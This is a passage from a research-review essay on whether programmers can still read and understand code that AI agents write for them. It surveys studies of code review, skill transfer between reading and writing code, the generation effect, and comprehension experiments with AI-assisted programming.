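*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing readers, in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI help, and others then extended the results without AI. Whether the earlier author had used AI made no significant difference to the second group's speed or the quality of their code. This is reassuring about ordinary maintenance, but the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and people had guided the AI throughout.

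Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers read code differently when they believe AI wrote it. Humans wrote all the code in the experiment, and some reviewers saw a passage labelled as AI-written while others saw the same passage without the label. Eye tracking showed that reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code, but didn't scan them any more closely. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't record who found them, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped.

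A direct test of Spinellis's claim would collect real faults that people and current AI models had made in the same tasks, remove any sign of who wrote what, and count how many of each the reviewers found. None of these studies did that, so the claim remains unproven, though it is plausible, especially given how readers use beacons.

### The case for not reading code

All of this matters less if people can stop reading code, and Haldar makes a strong case in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* that they often can. Nobody has ever understood every layer of a computer system, so the sensible aim is to understand the layer that matters for the decision being made. Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, which almost nobody inspects. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of applications, a specification (a statement of what the program should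 do) has already become the authoritative text, and AI can regenerate the code from it when needed.

One of Lyu's interviewees went further, suggesting that a team keep its specifications, its tests and the means of running them, and treat any version of the code as disposable. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software, and 67% of the 80 practitioners they surveyed rated it effective. It would eliminate comprehension debt, since nobody would need to maintain code that they could replace. The agents wouldn't have to be flawless, as long as the tests rejected bad versions.

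Haldar accepts that most agent-written code can't yet be treated like a compiler's output, because agents still make mistakes. Better agents would weaken this objection, but they would still work from ordinary specifications, which don't settle what should happen in every case as a compiler's source program does. For example, "Add 5 euros for delivery to orders under 50 euros" leaves open whether a discount covers delivery. For a 40-euro order with a 10% discount, one version of the shop's code might charge 40.50 euros and the next 41, and both would satisfy the specification. The shop can add a sentence to settle this, but only if someone notices the gap.

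Tests can fix such details if they test the right thing. Eighteen of Lyu's 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. One said teams judge agents by existing tests because those tests are already available, even when the standards behind them are out of date.

AI can write more tests, but someone has to know what they should require. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. But the AI had seen a description of each bug and its fix, and most of the people who wrote the existing tests did not know about the bugs. The result shows that AI is useful for stopping a known bug from coming back, but it does not show that AI-written tests would have found an unknown one.

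### Judging assertions instead of code

Another proposal is to have people review short, precise statements about the code in place of the code itself. An assertion is a statement that the computer checks while a program runs, stopping with an error if it is false. An AI might offer this one for the shop's binary search, where `result` is the position the function returns:

```
assert result == -1 or numbers[result] == wanted
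```

It says that the function either returns −1 or finds the right number. This is true of every correct binary search, but it is also true of the faulty one, because it doesn't say when −1 is the right answer. A second assertion would expose the fault:

```
assert result != -1 or wanted not in numbers
```

The two lines together are much shorter than the function and don't require any knowledge of midpoints or limits. But a reviewer who sees only the first line has to notice what is missing.

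Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people do this kind of checking. They showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, short functions with AI-generated assertions, and asked them to assume each function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too. The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. Experience made no detectable difference.

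In the most extreme example, the function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised that the correct version was right. People who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one, so some participants had probably stopped checking as soon as the assertion looked right.

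Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit, even when they matched the assertion exactly. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. The assertions came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers deliberately made half of them wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often current AI makes such mistakes. It is much better evidence of how well people catch them. Two minutes was often not enough for people to judge a single line of code correctly, and most lines get less attention than that in review.

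### Which checks avoid human comprehension

A check removes the need for human comprehension only if someone can use its result without understanding either the code or another text describing it. Most substitutes for reading code still require a person to judge something. The table shows several of these substitutes applied to the shop's delivery charge.

| Check | What it might show | What a person still has to judge |
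|---|---|---|
| Automatic analysis | No known bad patterns | Nothing, but the check can't detect a wrong rule |
| Tests | The result is 40.50 euros, as the test requires | Whether 40.50 is the right amount |
| Specification | Small orders carry a 5-euro charge | Whether it covers discounts |
| AI explanation | The change adds delivery to small orders | Whether it is accurate and leaves nothing out |
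| Diagram of the change | The refunds page also uses `order_total` | Whether refunds should change |
| AI reviewer | The discount also reduces the delivery charge | Whether the shop wants that |

It can still help a great deal to have the reader judge something other than the code. The shop's owner can't read Python but can say whether a customer should pay 40.50 or 41 euros. The diagram shows something the diff leaves out. Sahni and colleagues gave 12 developers a tool that draws such diagrams after each change by an agent. Over a week of their own work, the tool helped them see whether changes had stayed within the request and notice unexpected restructuring.

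A substitute for the code helps less when it is as hard to judge as the code, as Kaufman's assertions were, or leaves out the detail that matters. A good test of a substitute is therefore whether people find more faults using it than by reading the code for the same length of time. Kaufman and colleagues had no group that read the code for faults, so their experiment can't show which is better.

An AI reviewer that can reject changes by itself removes the need for human comprehension for some faults. A current model would very probably notice that the binary search skips the last remaining number, and no person would need to understand the loop. Whether the discount should cover delivery is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what the shop wants. One of Lyu's interviewees pointed out that developers often pass on such knowledge only by word of mouth, where an AI system can't look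 it up. Some teams have their agents stop and ask a person when the agents lack the knowledge to continue, and 84% of the survey's respondents rated this effective. The shop's owner can answer the delivery question without reading any code, but the agent first has to recognise that it needs to ask.

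## Whether practice in writing code builds skill in reading it

For some time, teams will probably need people who can read code well. Nearly all of today's experts have written and read a great deal of code, so their careers can't show which activity made them good readers. Psychologists have studied a small version of this question in the laboratory by having people practise reading or writing short instructions and then testing them on both. When practice at one task improves performance at another, researchers call this transfer.

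### How practice turns facts into rules

Most of these experiments test ACT (adaptive control of thought), a theory of learning by the psychologist John Anderson. In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) describes a learner who starts with facts, such as a textbook definition or a worked example. Facts can serve many purposes, but using them is slow because the learner has to keep them in mind while working out what to do. As the learner solves problems, the steps that worked combine into rules of the form "if this is the goal, then do that". The learner can apply a rule without recalling the facts behind it, and gets faster at applying it with each success.

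Anderson describes a student with about five hours' experience of LISP, an early programming language, who had to define a function for the first time. She copied the pattern of a textbook function that converts temperatures, and made several mistakes. Her second function was more complex, but she wrote it much faster. Other students solved the same two problems with a computer tutor. Their median number of errors in the form of the definition fell from two on the first problem to none on the second, and their median time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96.

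These rules work in only one direction. In LISP, the function `car` returns the first element of a list, so `(car '(a b c))` gives `a`. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, set out the two rules that a programmer can form from this fact:

| Task | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a result | The code applies `car` to a list that begins with x | Answer x |
| Write code | The program needs x, which comes first in a list | Use `car` |

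Someone predicting a result can already see `car` on the page, but someone writing code has to think of it. Similarly, in the shop's code, a reader of `total * (1 - discount)` has to work out that it takes off a discount, while a writer starts with the discount and has to come up with the formula.

According to ACT, practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two tasks use the same rules. Predicting and writing use different rules, so practice at one should not help with the other, even though both depend on the same fact. Researchers call this claim use specificity.

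The theory also predicts a lot of transfer between tasks that look different but use the same rules. In one of Anderson's experiments, people practised with one text editor for two days and then switched to a second, which had different command names but required nearly the same steps. They were almost as fast as people on their third day with the second editor. Transfer to a third editor, in which people made changes quite differently, was much smaller. Four days of retyping a marked-up text helped people with the third editor nearly as much as practice with the other editors did.

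### Experiments on practice in one direction

McKendree and Anderson tested use specificity with LISP in an experiment published in 1987. For four days, people practised predicting the results of expressions made up of one, two or three functions. At the end of the first and fourth days, they also had to do the reverse for a few problems, writing an expression that would turn given inputs into a given result. Anderson reports these averages:

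| Measure | First day | Fourth day |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 58% | 85% |
| Time per prediction | 18.2 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Correct written expressions | 71% | 74% |

Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points on the practised task and by only three on the other. Anderson concluded that there was little transfer, but the design could have hidden some. The first writing test came after a day of practice at predicting, so it would have missed any transfer during that day, when people were probably still learning what each function did. The researchers timed only the predictions, so they would have missed any gain in writing speed. The experiment also tested whether reading helps writing, not the reverse.

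Practice had narrow effects even within the prediction task. Some pairs of functions appeared together three times as often as others, although all the functions appeared equally often overall. People averaged 6.55 seconds to work out the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds for the rarer ones. They had apparently learned the frequent pairs as units, much as experts hold several lines of code as one chunk.

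In a 1988 study by Kessler, summarised by Anderson and colleagues, one group practised predicting the results of LISP code and another practised writing code to produce a desired result. Each group was much better at the task it had practised. Practice at reading code therefore appears to improve reading more than the same amount of practice at writing does. The writing practice may still have helped with reading, but comparing two groups that both practised doesn't show how well either would have done without practice.

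An earlier experiment by Neves and Anderson used logical proofs instead of code, but the task was in some ways closer to code review. Participants spent ten days practising justifying each step of a finished proof. This did little to improve their ability to produce proofs. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers informally judged the proofs that participants produced.

### Knowledge that works in both directions

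Nancy Pennington, who had earlier studied how professionals read FORTRAN and COBOL, tested the theory more strictly with two colleagues in *Transfer of Training Between Cognitive Subskills* (Pennington et al., 1995). They simulated the rules people need to predict what LISP instructions do and to write them, and calculated how much transfer ACT would allow between the two tasks. They then trained people and tested them on both. Like Kessler, they found that people did better on the task they had practised, but they also found substantially more transfer than the simulation had predicted. Anderson and colleagues describe this more modestly as "some transfer". Both descriptions can be right if the prediction was very low.

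In a final study, Pennington et al. found evidence that the additional transfer came from factual knowledge that people had elaborated during training. For example, someone practising with `car` might notice that the first element of `((a b) (c d))` is itself a list, `(a b)`. That fact helps with both predicting and writing. Pennington et al. concluded that the usual emphasis on rules leads to overestimating how far knowledge is tied to one use.

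People can also use remembered examples in both directions. Anderson and colleagues had people memorise eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 and again on Monday at 4. The hidden rule was that the second session always came two days later and one hour earlier. People then spent four or five days working out one time from the other, mostly in a fixed direction for each sport. They gradually improved in the practised direction, as ACT predicts, but they also had an advantage when a problem repeated an example they had seen.

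People can't reverse a rule for working out the second time from the first, but if they remember both times, they can give either. Rabinowitz and Goldberg found this with sums such as D + 3 = G, in which people count forward through the alphabet. People who had practised only a small set of these sums were also quick to solve them in reverse, as in G − 3. Similarly, programmers who remember a programming plan as a single unit, such as one for finding a maximum, may be able to recognise it as well as write it. This is an inference, since the two experiments used times and letters rather than code.

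Later theory also allows for more transfer. Taatgen's *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* breaks skills into very small operations, such as moving or comparing single pieces of information, that do not depend on what the information is about. Learning combines these operations into larger units that other tasks can reuse. On this view, reading and writing code could share useful parts even if they share no complete rule.

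### What this means for a reader who stops writing

Pennington's results suggest that reading and writing code draw on shared knowledge. If so, writing code helps people read it, but reading can build that knowledge too. If the two skills were completely separate, writing would never have helped programmers read, so giving it up would not make them worse readers, and future reviewers would simply need practice at reviewing.

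So neither result supports the view that people must write code to become good readers. For that to be true, writing would have to teach something that readers need and can't learn by reading. Programmers might learn such a thing by choosing a design that seems sensible and having to repair it a year later, but experiments with one-line answers can't test this.

Real programming also mixes reading and writing more than the laboratory tasks do. If use specificity holds, reviewers who imagine their own version of a change are relying on practice at writing, or at least at design. People who write code read it to check it and trace it when it goes wrong. A job writing code would therefore provide practice in both skills even if they were separate. People who delegate the writing lose this practice unless they read the agent's code just as carefully.

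Anderson warns that students who copy answers get better only at copying. By the same reasoning, someone who always asks an agent for code mainly gets better at asking. How much better they get at reading code depends on what they do with the code they receive.

Having to find their own mistakes may also help people learn to recognise errors. Lewis and Anderson had people learn an adventure game in which a wrong move could lead to a dead end. Some found out immediately when they had made such a move, while others had to discover it by exploring further. Those who found out immediately made more correct moves, but the others were better at recognising that something had gone wrong. Reviewers need this skill, and both debugging their own programs and reviewing faulty ones would give them practice at it.

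These experiments tested learning, so they provide little evidence about whether an experienced programmer's reading gets worse after they stop writing. In another of Anderson's experiments, people used a text editor for two days, switched for two days to a version with rearranged keys, and then returned to the original. They picked up roughly where they had left off. But their break lasted only two days, and they still used most of the same rules in the rearranged editor, whereas a programmer who hands all the writing to an agent may not write a function for years.

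### Links between reading and writing in students' exams

Computer science teachers have looked in exam results for a connection between reading and writing code. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the answers of 38 students at the end of a first course in Java. In separate questions, students traced code, explained in plain English what a piece of code did, and wrote code. Before comparing these skills, the researchers used marks on an essay question to adjust for general differences between students.

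Students' scores for tracing code with loops accounted for 39% of the variance in their code-writing scores, and their scores for explaining code accounted for 31%. Tracing code without loops had no significant link to writing. Variance is a measure of how widely scores differ between students. If tracing accounted for all of it, a student's tracing score would predict their writing score exactly.

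Tracing loops accounted for 39% of the variance on its own, and explaining accounted for 31%. Together they accounted for 46%, much less than the sum, because students who were good at one tended to be good at the other. Tracing added 15 percentage points to what explaining accounted for, and explaining added 7 to what tracing accounted for. Several later papers quote the 15% and 7% as the amount each skill accounted for on its own, which makes the links look much weaker than they were.

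In *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, Venables, Tan and Lister repeated the analysis with 32 students at another university, using the students' scores without the earlier adjustments.

| Variance in writing scores explained by | Lopez | Venables |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing code with loops | 39% | 50% |
| Explaining code | 31% | 49% |
| Both | 46% | 66% |

The 66% is high for an exam. By comparison, students' scores on two writing questions that needed loops explained 54% of the variance in their scores on a third that didn't. But the figures depended heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Scores on tracing simple loops explained 51% of the variance in writing scores, while scores on tracing loops with conditions inside them explained only 27%.

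The link between tracing and writing code also looked more like a threshold than a straight line. Students who got fewer than about half the tracing questions right rarely wrote good code, but above that level, better tracing went with only slightly better writing. Of the 24 students above the threshold, 12 explained both pieces of code correctly, and 83% of them did well on the two writing questions that needed loops, compared with 17% of the other 12.

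Lister, Fidge and Teague's *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* reports a similar pattern among 146 students learning Python, all of whom had already done well on easier questions. Of those who answered all three tracing questions correctly, 65% wrote a good answer to the writing question, compared with 11% of those who answered only one correctly. One student wrote good code despite doing poorly at both tracing and explaining, so people don't always learn the skills in the same order. The researchers suggest that students need some ability to trace and explain code before they can write it systematically, but that all three skills then improve together. Writing gives students a reason to inspect their own code and trace it when it fails.

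Other researchers have mostly found links too. A study by Simon and others found no evidence for or against one, but it had little data and its questions were not carefully designed for the purpose.

### Why correlations can't show which skill comes first

Students who trace code well may also write it well because learning to trace helped them write, or the reverse. Venables and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that students who work harder get better at everything. Students who reason well in general might also do better at everything. Each explanation would produce higher scores on both tracing and writing questions in an end-of-term exam.

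Venables and colleagues think the threshold supports the idea that students need some tracing skill before they can write code. That interpretation is reasonable but not conclusive, because a student might be below the threshold as a result of having written almost no code all term.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, showed that more data doesn't solve the problem. They studied an introductory Python course for students outside technical subjects, in which 674 students took the first exam and 612 took the final. The exams tested tracing, explaining and writing code, as well as putting shuffled lines of code in order. Students could run code on a computer during the exams, so most of the tracing questions asked for a missing value that would make a program produce a given output.

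The researchers compared possible diagrams of the four skills, in which an arrow from one skill to another means that the first predicts the second. They considered 151 diagrams in which writing never predicted another skill, and 458 without that restriction. Across the course's four exams, 29 diagrams tied for the best fit to their exam's results. No diagram was among the best for more than one exam, and some of the best diagrams linked the same two skills with arrows in opposite directions. A simplified version of Lopez's diagram ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th out of the 151 on the four exams, although similar diagrams were among the best for two of them.

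Fowler and colleagues think so many diagrams fit the data because the skills are so closely related. If scores on two skills almost always rise and fall together, statistics from a single exam can't show which skill affects the other. Lopez and colleagues had warned against reading the arrows in their own diagram as evidence of cause.

To test whether practice in one skill builds another, researchers can change one and measure the effect on the other. Fowler and colleagues suggest teaching four skills in different orders to different groups of students, ideally assigned at random. There are 24 possible orders, so a single university would struggle to test them all, but an online course with many students might manage it.

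### Kumar's experiments with tracing practice

Kumar's experiments came closer to showing cause and effect because they had students practise one of the skills. In the first, as Fowler and colleagues describe it, students took a code-writing test, worked through a set of tracing problems and then took another writing test. They did significantly better on the second test, specifically in using correct syntax. In 2015, Kumar asked whether tracing practice also improves the semantics of students' code, meaning what the code does. Fowler and colleagues report that this study found a strong correlation between tracing and writing, which doesn't establish that practice caused an improvement.

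Pennington's explanation fits both the first result and McKendree and Anderson's reasonably well, although the two seem to conflict. In McKendree and Anderson's LISP experiment, several days of predicting results barely improved writing. A student who traces a loop also sees how to write one correctly, and can use that knowledge in either task. Tracing helps much less with deciding when a program needs a loop. People in the LISP experiment may have learned most of the useful facts on the first day, before anyone tested their writing.

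The improvement Kumar found may not all come from practice at tracing, since people often do better on a second test simply because they have taken the first. A comparison with students who took both tests without practising tracing would separate the two effects. Like McKendree and Anderson, Kumar tested whether reading helps people write. An experiment on future reviewers would instead have to give some people practice at writing and then test how well they read.

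### How far this is from professional review

Kessler's and Pennington's LISP experiments are the most direct evidence that practice in writing helps less with reading than practice in reading does, but their tasks were very different from code review. Participants worked with short instructions and were told exactly what to work out. A reviewer may have to understand several hundred lines, determine their purpose and decide whether the author should have written something else.

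Students' exam questions are somewhat closer to reviewing code, because explaining code means working out its purpose. But one piece that Venables's students had to explain was only three lines long and swapped two values. Venables and colleagues warn that the links they found may not last as programmers develop, just as children who begin reading by sounding out words later read in other ways. Studies of students in a second programming course have already reached contradictory conclusions about how tracing and writing are related.

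It is unclear which way years of experience would change these results. In the experiments with days and times, the advantage in the practised direction grew over several days, which suggests that reading and writing might become more separate with practice. But professionals build up far more factual knowledge than someone who has spent a week with LISP, and they can use it for both reading and writing. Baum's experiment doesn't settle the question, because nearly all of its professional reviewers still programmed every week.

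The researchers also knew the right answers to the exam and LISP tasks in advance. In review, someone may still need to decide what the right answer is, as with the shop's delivery charge.

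## How well programmers understand programs that AI wrote for them

Writing a program may help people understand that program, whether or not it makes them better at reading code in general. Most programmers would say it obviously does, but researchers had hardly tested this before AI began writing code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that none of the 95 experiments in Wyrich's mapping measured how well people understood their own code. Jacob Krüger and others had studied what developers remember of systems they had worked on, relying partly on the developers' own estimates.

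### Why writing a program might help

Someone who adds the shop's delivery charge by hand has to put the two new lines above or below the discount. They may choose the wrong place, but they have a chance to notice that the order matters. If they ask an agent to make the change instead, they might not learn that there was a choice.

Programmers who write their own code can also learn from their errors. If a programmer's first binary search fails on a list that contains only one order, they find out exactly what the loop condition does and will probably check it first next time. Five of Oertel's participants said they had learned where to look for faults from mistakes they made while programming.

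People who write a program probably also remember its text better than people who only read it, and they usually spend longer on it. These are weaker explanations for why writers might understand a program better, because remembering its text is different from understanding it, and a reader could also spend longer on it.

### The generation effect

Psychologists have found that people remember words better when they generate them than when they read them. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) gave this finding its name. In the paper's first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards, each with a pair of words. Half the students read complete pairs, such as "rapid–fast". The others saw "rapid–f", knew that the second word was a synonym of the first, and had to supply "fast". Everyone said both words aloud.

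The students then had to pick out the second words from sets of three. Those who had supplied the words recognised significantly more of them and were more confident. The result was similar for opposites, rhymes and other kinds of pairs. It also held when everyone had exactly four seconds per card, so extra study time can't explain it.

In a later experiment, supplying words helped people remember those words, but not the words printed beside them. A further test, which used recall instead of recognition, made this result less certain. If memory for code works the same way, people who use AI should remember their own prompts better than the code it returns.

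The psychologist Larry Jacoby found a larger effect in the same year. An appreciation of his early research, *Larry Jacoby*, reports that people recalled about 57% of words they had completed from a clue such as "foot–sh", compared with 26% of words they had read. But the advantage disappeared if they had read the complete pair immediately beforehand. By analogy, typing out an AI's solution just after reading it may do little to help a programmer remember it.

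The effect is usually smaller than Jacoby's figures suggest. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a larger effect for simple tasks. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found that experiments exaggerate the effect when the same people both read and generate words, partly because people may pay less attention to the words they only have to read.

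Memory for words may also be a poor guide to learning from longer texts. In Schindler and Richter (2025), *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, people either read passages from psychology textbooks or put the passages' scrambled sentences in order. Five of the seven experiments fixed the study time, and the analysis of the other two adjusted for it. Sorting the sentences never improved recall of the ideas, and in four experiments the readers recalled more.

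Sorting sentences and completing words are both very different from writing a program. This research makes it plausible that people remember code they wrote, but it gives much less reason to think that they understand it better than someone who has read it carefully for the same length of time.

### Oertel's experiment with planted faults

Oertel and colleagues tested programmers on code they had just produced. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one solution alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third task. Participants didn't know that their understanding would be tested afterwards, and their solutions had to pass automated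 tests before they could move on.

The researchers then added mutations to the code, which are small deliberate faults such as a reversed condition or a plus sign changed to a minus. They put four in each of the participant's own solutions and five in a prepared solution to the task the participant had only read about. Participants could see the task description and marked whatever they thought was wrong, without running the code.

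| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per mutation found (modelled) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found mutations that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times account for differences between tasks and people. People took about 2.7 times as long with unseen code as with self-written code (87.2 divided by 32.5), or 168% longer. The paper reverses the two conditions and gives the difference as 268%.

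All the differences in modelled time were statistically significant, but the difference between self-written and AI-produced code was only narrowly so (p = 0.043) and was much smaller than the difference between AI-produced and unseen code. People apparently learn a good deal about a program by prompting for it and then checking and integrating the result, even if they write little of the code themselves.

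How much they learned seems to have depended on how they used the AI. Oertel and colleagues measured how many lines of each final solution came from the AI, and how much of the task description the person had copied into their prompts. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find mutations, and those who scored high on both took longer still. People who rated themselves as more proficient with AI were also slower. But this analysis was unplanned and used one AI-assisted solution per person. People may also have relied more on the AI because they found the task hard.

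### How much of the gap is memory

We can roughly estimate how people found the mutations by multiplying the share they found by the share of those they attributed to memory. In code they wrote themselves, they found roughly 52 of every 100 mutations from memory and 36 in some other way. In code produced with AI, they found about 27 from memory and 53 in some other way. The advantage in self-written code therefore came entirely from mutations people said they remembered. They might have found many of those by reasoning as well, but the experiment can't show this.

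Memory helps programmers notice when someone has altered correct code they wrote. If a programmer wrote the shop's binary search with `low <= high` and a colleague later changed it to `low < high`, the programmer might spot the change immediately. But if the programmer had written `low < high` in the first place, the faulty line would match their memory. Oertel's participants started with code that had passed its tests, so the experiment mostly measured how well people notice changes to correct code, rather than how well they find an author's own mistakes in a new program.

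Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall rather than comprehension. In their defence, they note that people who rated their understanding of a solution more highly also found its mutations faster, but those ratings could reflect memory too. Only 12 of the 33 people whose ratings they analysed said they understood their self-written solution better than the one they produced with AI, while 18 rated the two equally.

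### How much of the gap is time

Participants spent an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds programming alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds programming with the AI. The extra ten minutes or so with their own code could explain part of the difference, and the analysis did not adjust for it. An adjustment would be hard to interpret, because people spend some of that time making the decisions and mistakes that are supposed to teach them about the program.

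A better test would ask some people to study the generated code for the ten minutes they saved. Slamecka and Graf's results suggest that people who wrote the code themselves would keep some advantage, but Schindler and Richter's suggest that they might not. In Oertel's experiment, people did not use the saved time this way. Screen recordings showed about the same kinds of checks in both conditions. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one said he was done once the tests passed.

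For a task this small, that may have been a sensible choice. Using AI saved ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the later search for mutations, although people also missed about one more mutation in every twelve. Each solution was a single Java method, a function that belongs to a larger unit of code. Some participants said the difference in their understanding was negligible at this size but expected it to grow in larger programs.

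The AI was also weak by current standards: a small model, Qwen3-32B, running on the researchers' own computer with its reasoning mode switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. Participants often had to correct it or explain more, which exposed them to the code. A current agent would probably complete all three tasks from one prompt, and the person who wrote that prompt might know little more about the code than someone who had never seen it. But Oertel and colleagues suggest that a better model's code might be closer to what people expect, and so easier to understand.

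### Building a game with an agent

An experiment with a coding agent found a larger gap. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe that has a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

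The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program from memory, though some questions included short extracts from it.

| Task in the question | Score with the agent | Score with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in the program | 70% | 79% |
| Say which of two equivalent extracts is from the program | 59% | 96% |
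| Say what a piece of the code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

The second row shows the largest difference. The students who used the agent scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could barely recognise their own code. This fits the generation effect, but it matters less in practice because a programmer who can't recall which of two equivalent versions they used can open the file. The 23-point gap in the third row is more worrying, because the students could see the code when they were asked what it was for.

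The two groups predicted the effects of a change equally well, which is probably the most useful of these skills in a code review. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves. The second explanation seems more likely, since both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong and students in both had watched their game running.

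As in Oertel's experiment, the people who wrote more of the program themselves also spent longer on it. The students with the agent also had more to remember, since their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the other group. The gap in understanding remained after the researchers adjusted for how many requirements each program met, but they did not adjust for its length. The design is stronger than Oertel's in one respect. Each student used only one tool for the main task, so the contrast between tools can't have affected how much attention anyone paid.

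### Prior skill and later changes

Before the experiment, the students took a short quiz on web programming. Those who did well generally understood their programs better afterwards, whichever tool they had used. Among students who used the chatbot, those who did well on the quiz also produced better programs. Among students who used the agent, the weaker ones produced programs about as good as those of the stronger ones but understood them less, so a manager could not have told from the finished programs alone who understood them.

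The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let the edits be accepted automatically with their next prompt averaged 62%. But the file-by-file group had also done better on the quiz, and its average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%.

Poor understanding should matter most when someone has to change the program. The students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. This time, everyone had only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

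Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects cancelling out. In their statistical model, the agent's better starting code raised scores on the new task by about 18 percentage points, while poorer understanding lowered them by about 20 points. This is reasonable, but the researchers did not control how well anyone understood their program, so other differences between the students could have produced the same pattern. For planning a project, the overall result is probably more useful than the explanation. Having used an agent neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt people when they had to continue largely without it.

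### Adding to an existing program

Professional programmers more often change an existing program than start a new one. In the Copilot experiment that Qiao and Haque first reported, 18 students did this kind of work. The current version of the report, by Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), includes 15 of them. These students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

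This result is compatible with the other two because Qiao and colleagues asked mainly about the existing application, which the students had not written in either condition. Copilot changed only how much of that code they needed to read. The students all worked without Copilot first, so they should have known the application better by the second round, but their scores did not rise. They may also have been tired by then.

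Among the students who used Copilot, the eight who understood the application best switched from writing code to viewing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. One student passed nine tests but scored zero on the questions about what would happen if existing code were removed. Going back to look at the code may improve understanding, or people who already understand a program may know better what to look at.

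### Reviewing code that someone else prompted

A reviewer who neither wrote a change nor prompted for it is most like the participants in Oertel's study who looked for mutations in code they had not seen before. Those participants missed a third of the mutations, and about one in eight of their markings was wrong. Unlike many reviewers, they had a full description of what the code should do, had only one short method to read, and could probably guess that it contained faults. But reviewers in a firm may do better because they know the rest of the program.

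Reviewers had to understand code they hadn't written long before AI, but they could usually question the person who wrote it. Someone who only prompted an AI for the code may know less about it, and someone who accepted everything without looking may know hardly more than the reviewer. A team that used to have both the author and a reviewer check the code may now have only the reviewer's check.

In Balepur's results, the students who used the agent were as good as the others at predicting how their program would behave, but worse at explaining what parts of the code were for. This suggests that it is still worth asking the person who prompted for a program how it should behave. A colleague who prompted for the shop's delivery charge can probably say whether a customer should pay 40.50 or 41 euros. But if the reviewer asks why the new lines come before the discount, the colleague may have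 to work out the answer from the code, just as the reviewer would.

Reviewers' familiarity with the rest of the program could also decline. In Woodruff's figures, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews. If they knew it because they had written parts of it, their knowledge will go out of date as agents replace those parts. They can rebuild it by reading, and the Microsoft records suggest that a few reviews of the same code help considerably. But reading takes time, and in Oertel's experiment, people who had just saved ten minutes did not use that time to read the code.

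## Whether reading expertise still grows when AI does the writing

A programmer may know little about the code an agent wrote today and still become good at reading code, if they learn something from each program that helps them read the next. The experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur's team couldn't detect this, because they tested people on programs those people had just produced. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer by testing knowledge that people could apply to other programs.

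### Learning a new library with and without AI

A library is ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. For example, the shop's checkout could ask a bank to approve a card and, while waiting, ask the warehouse whether the goods are in stock.

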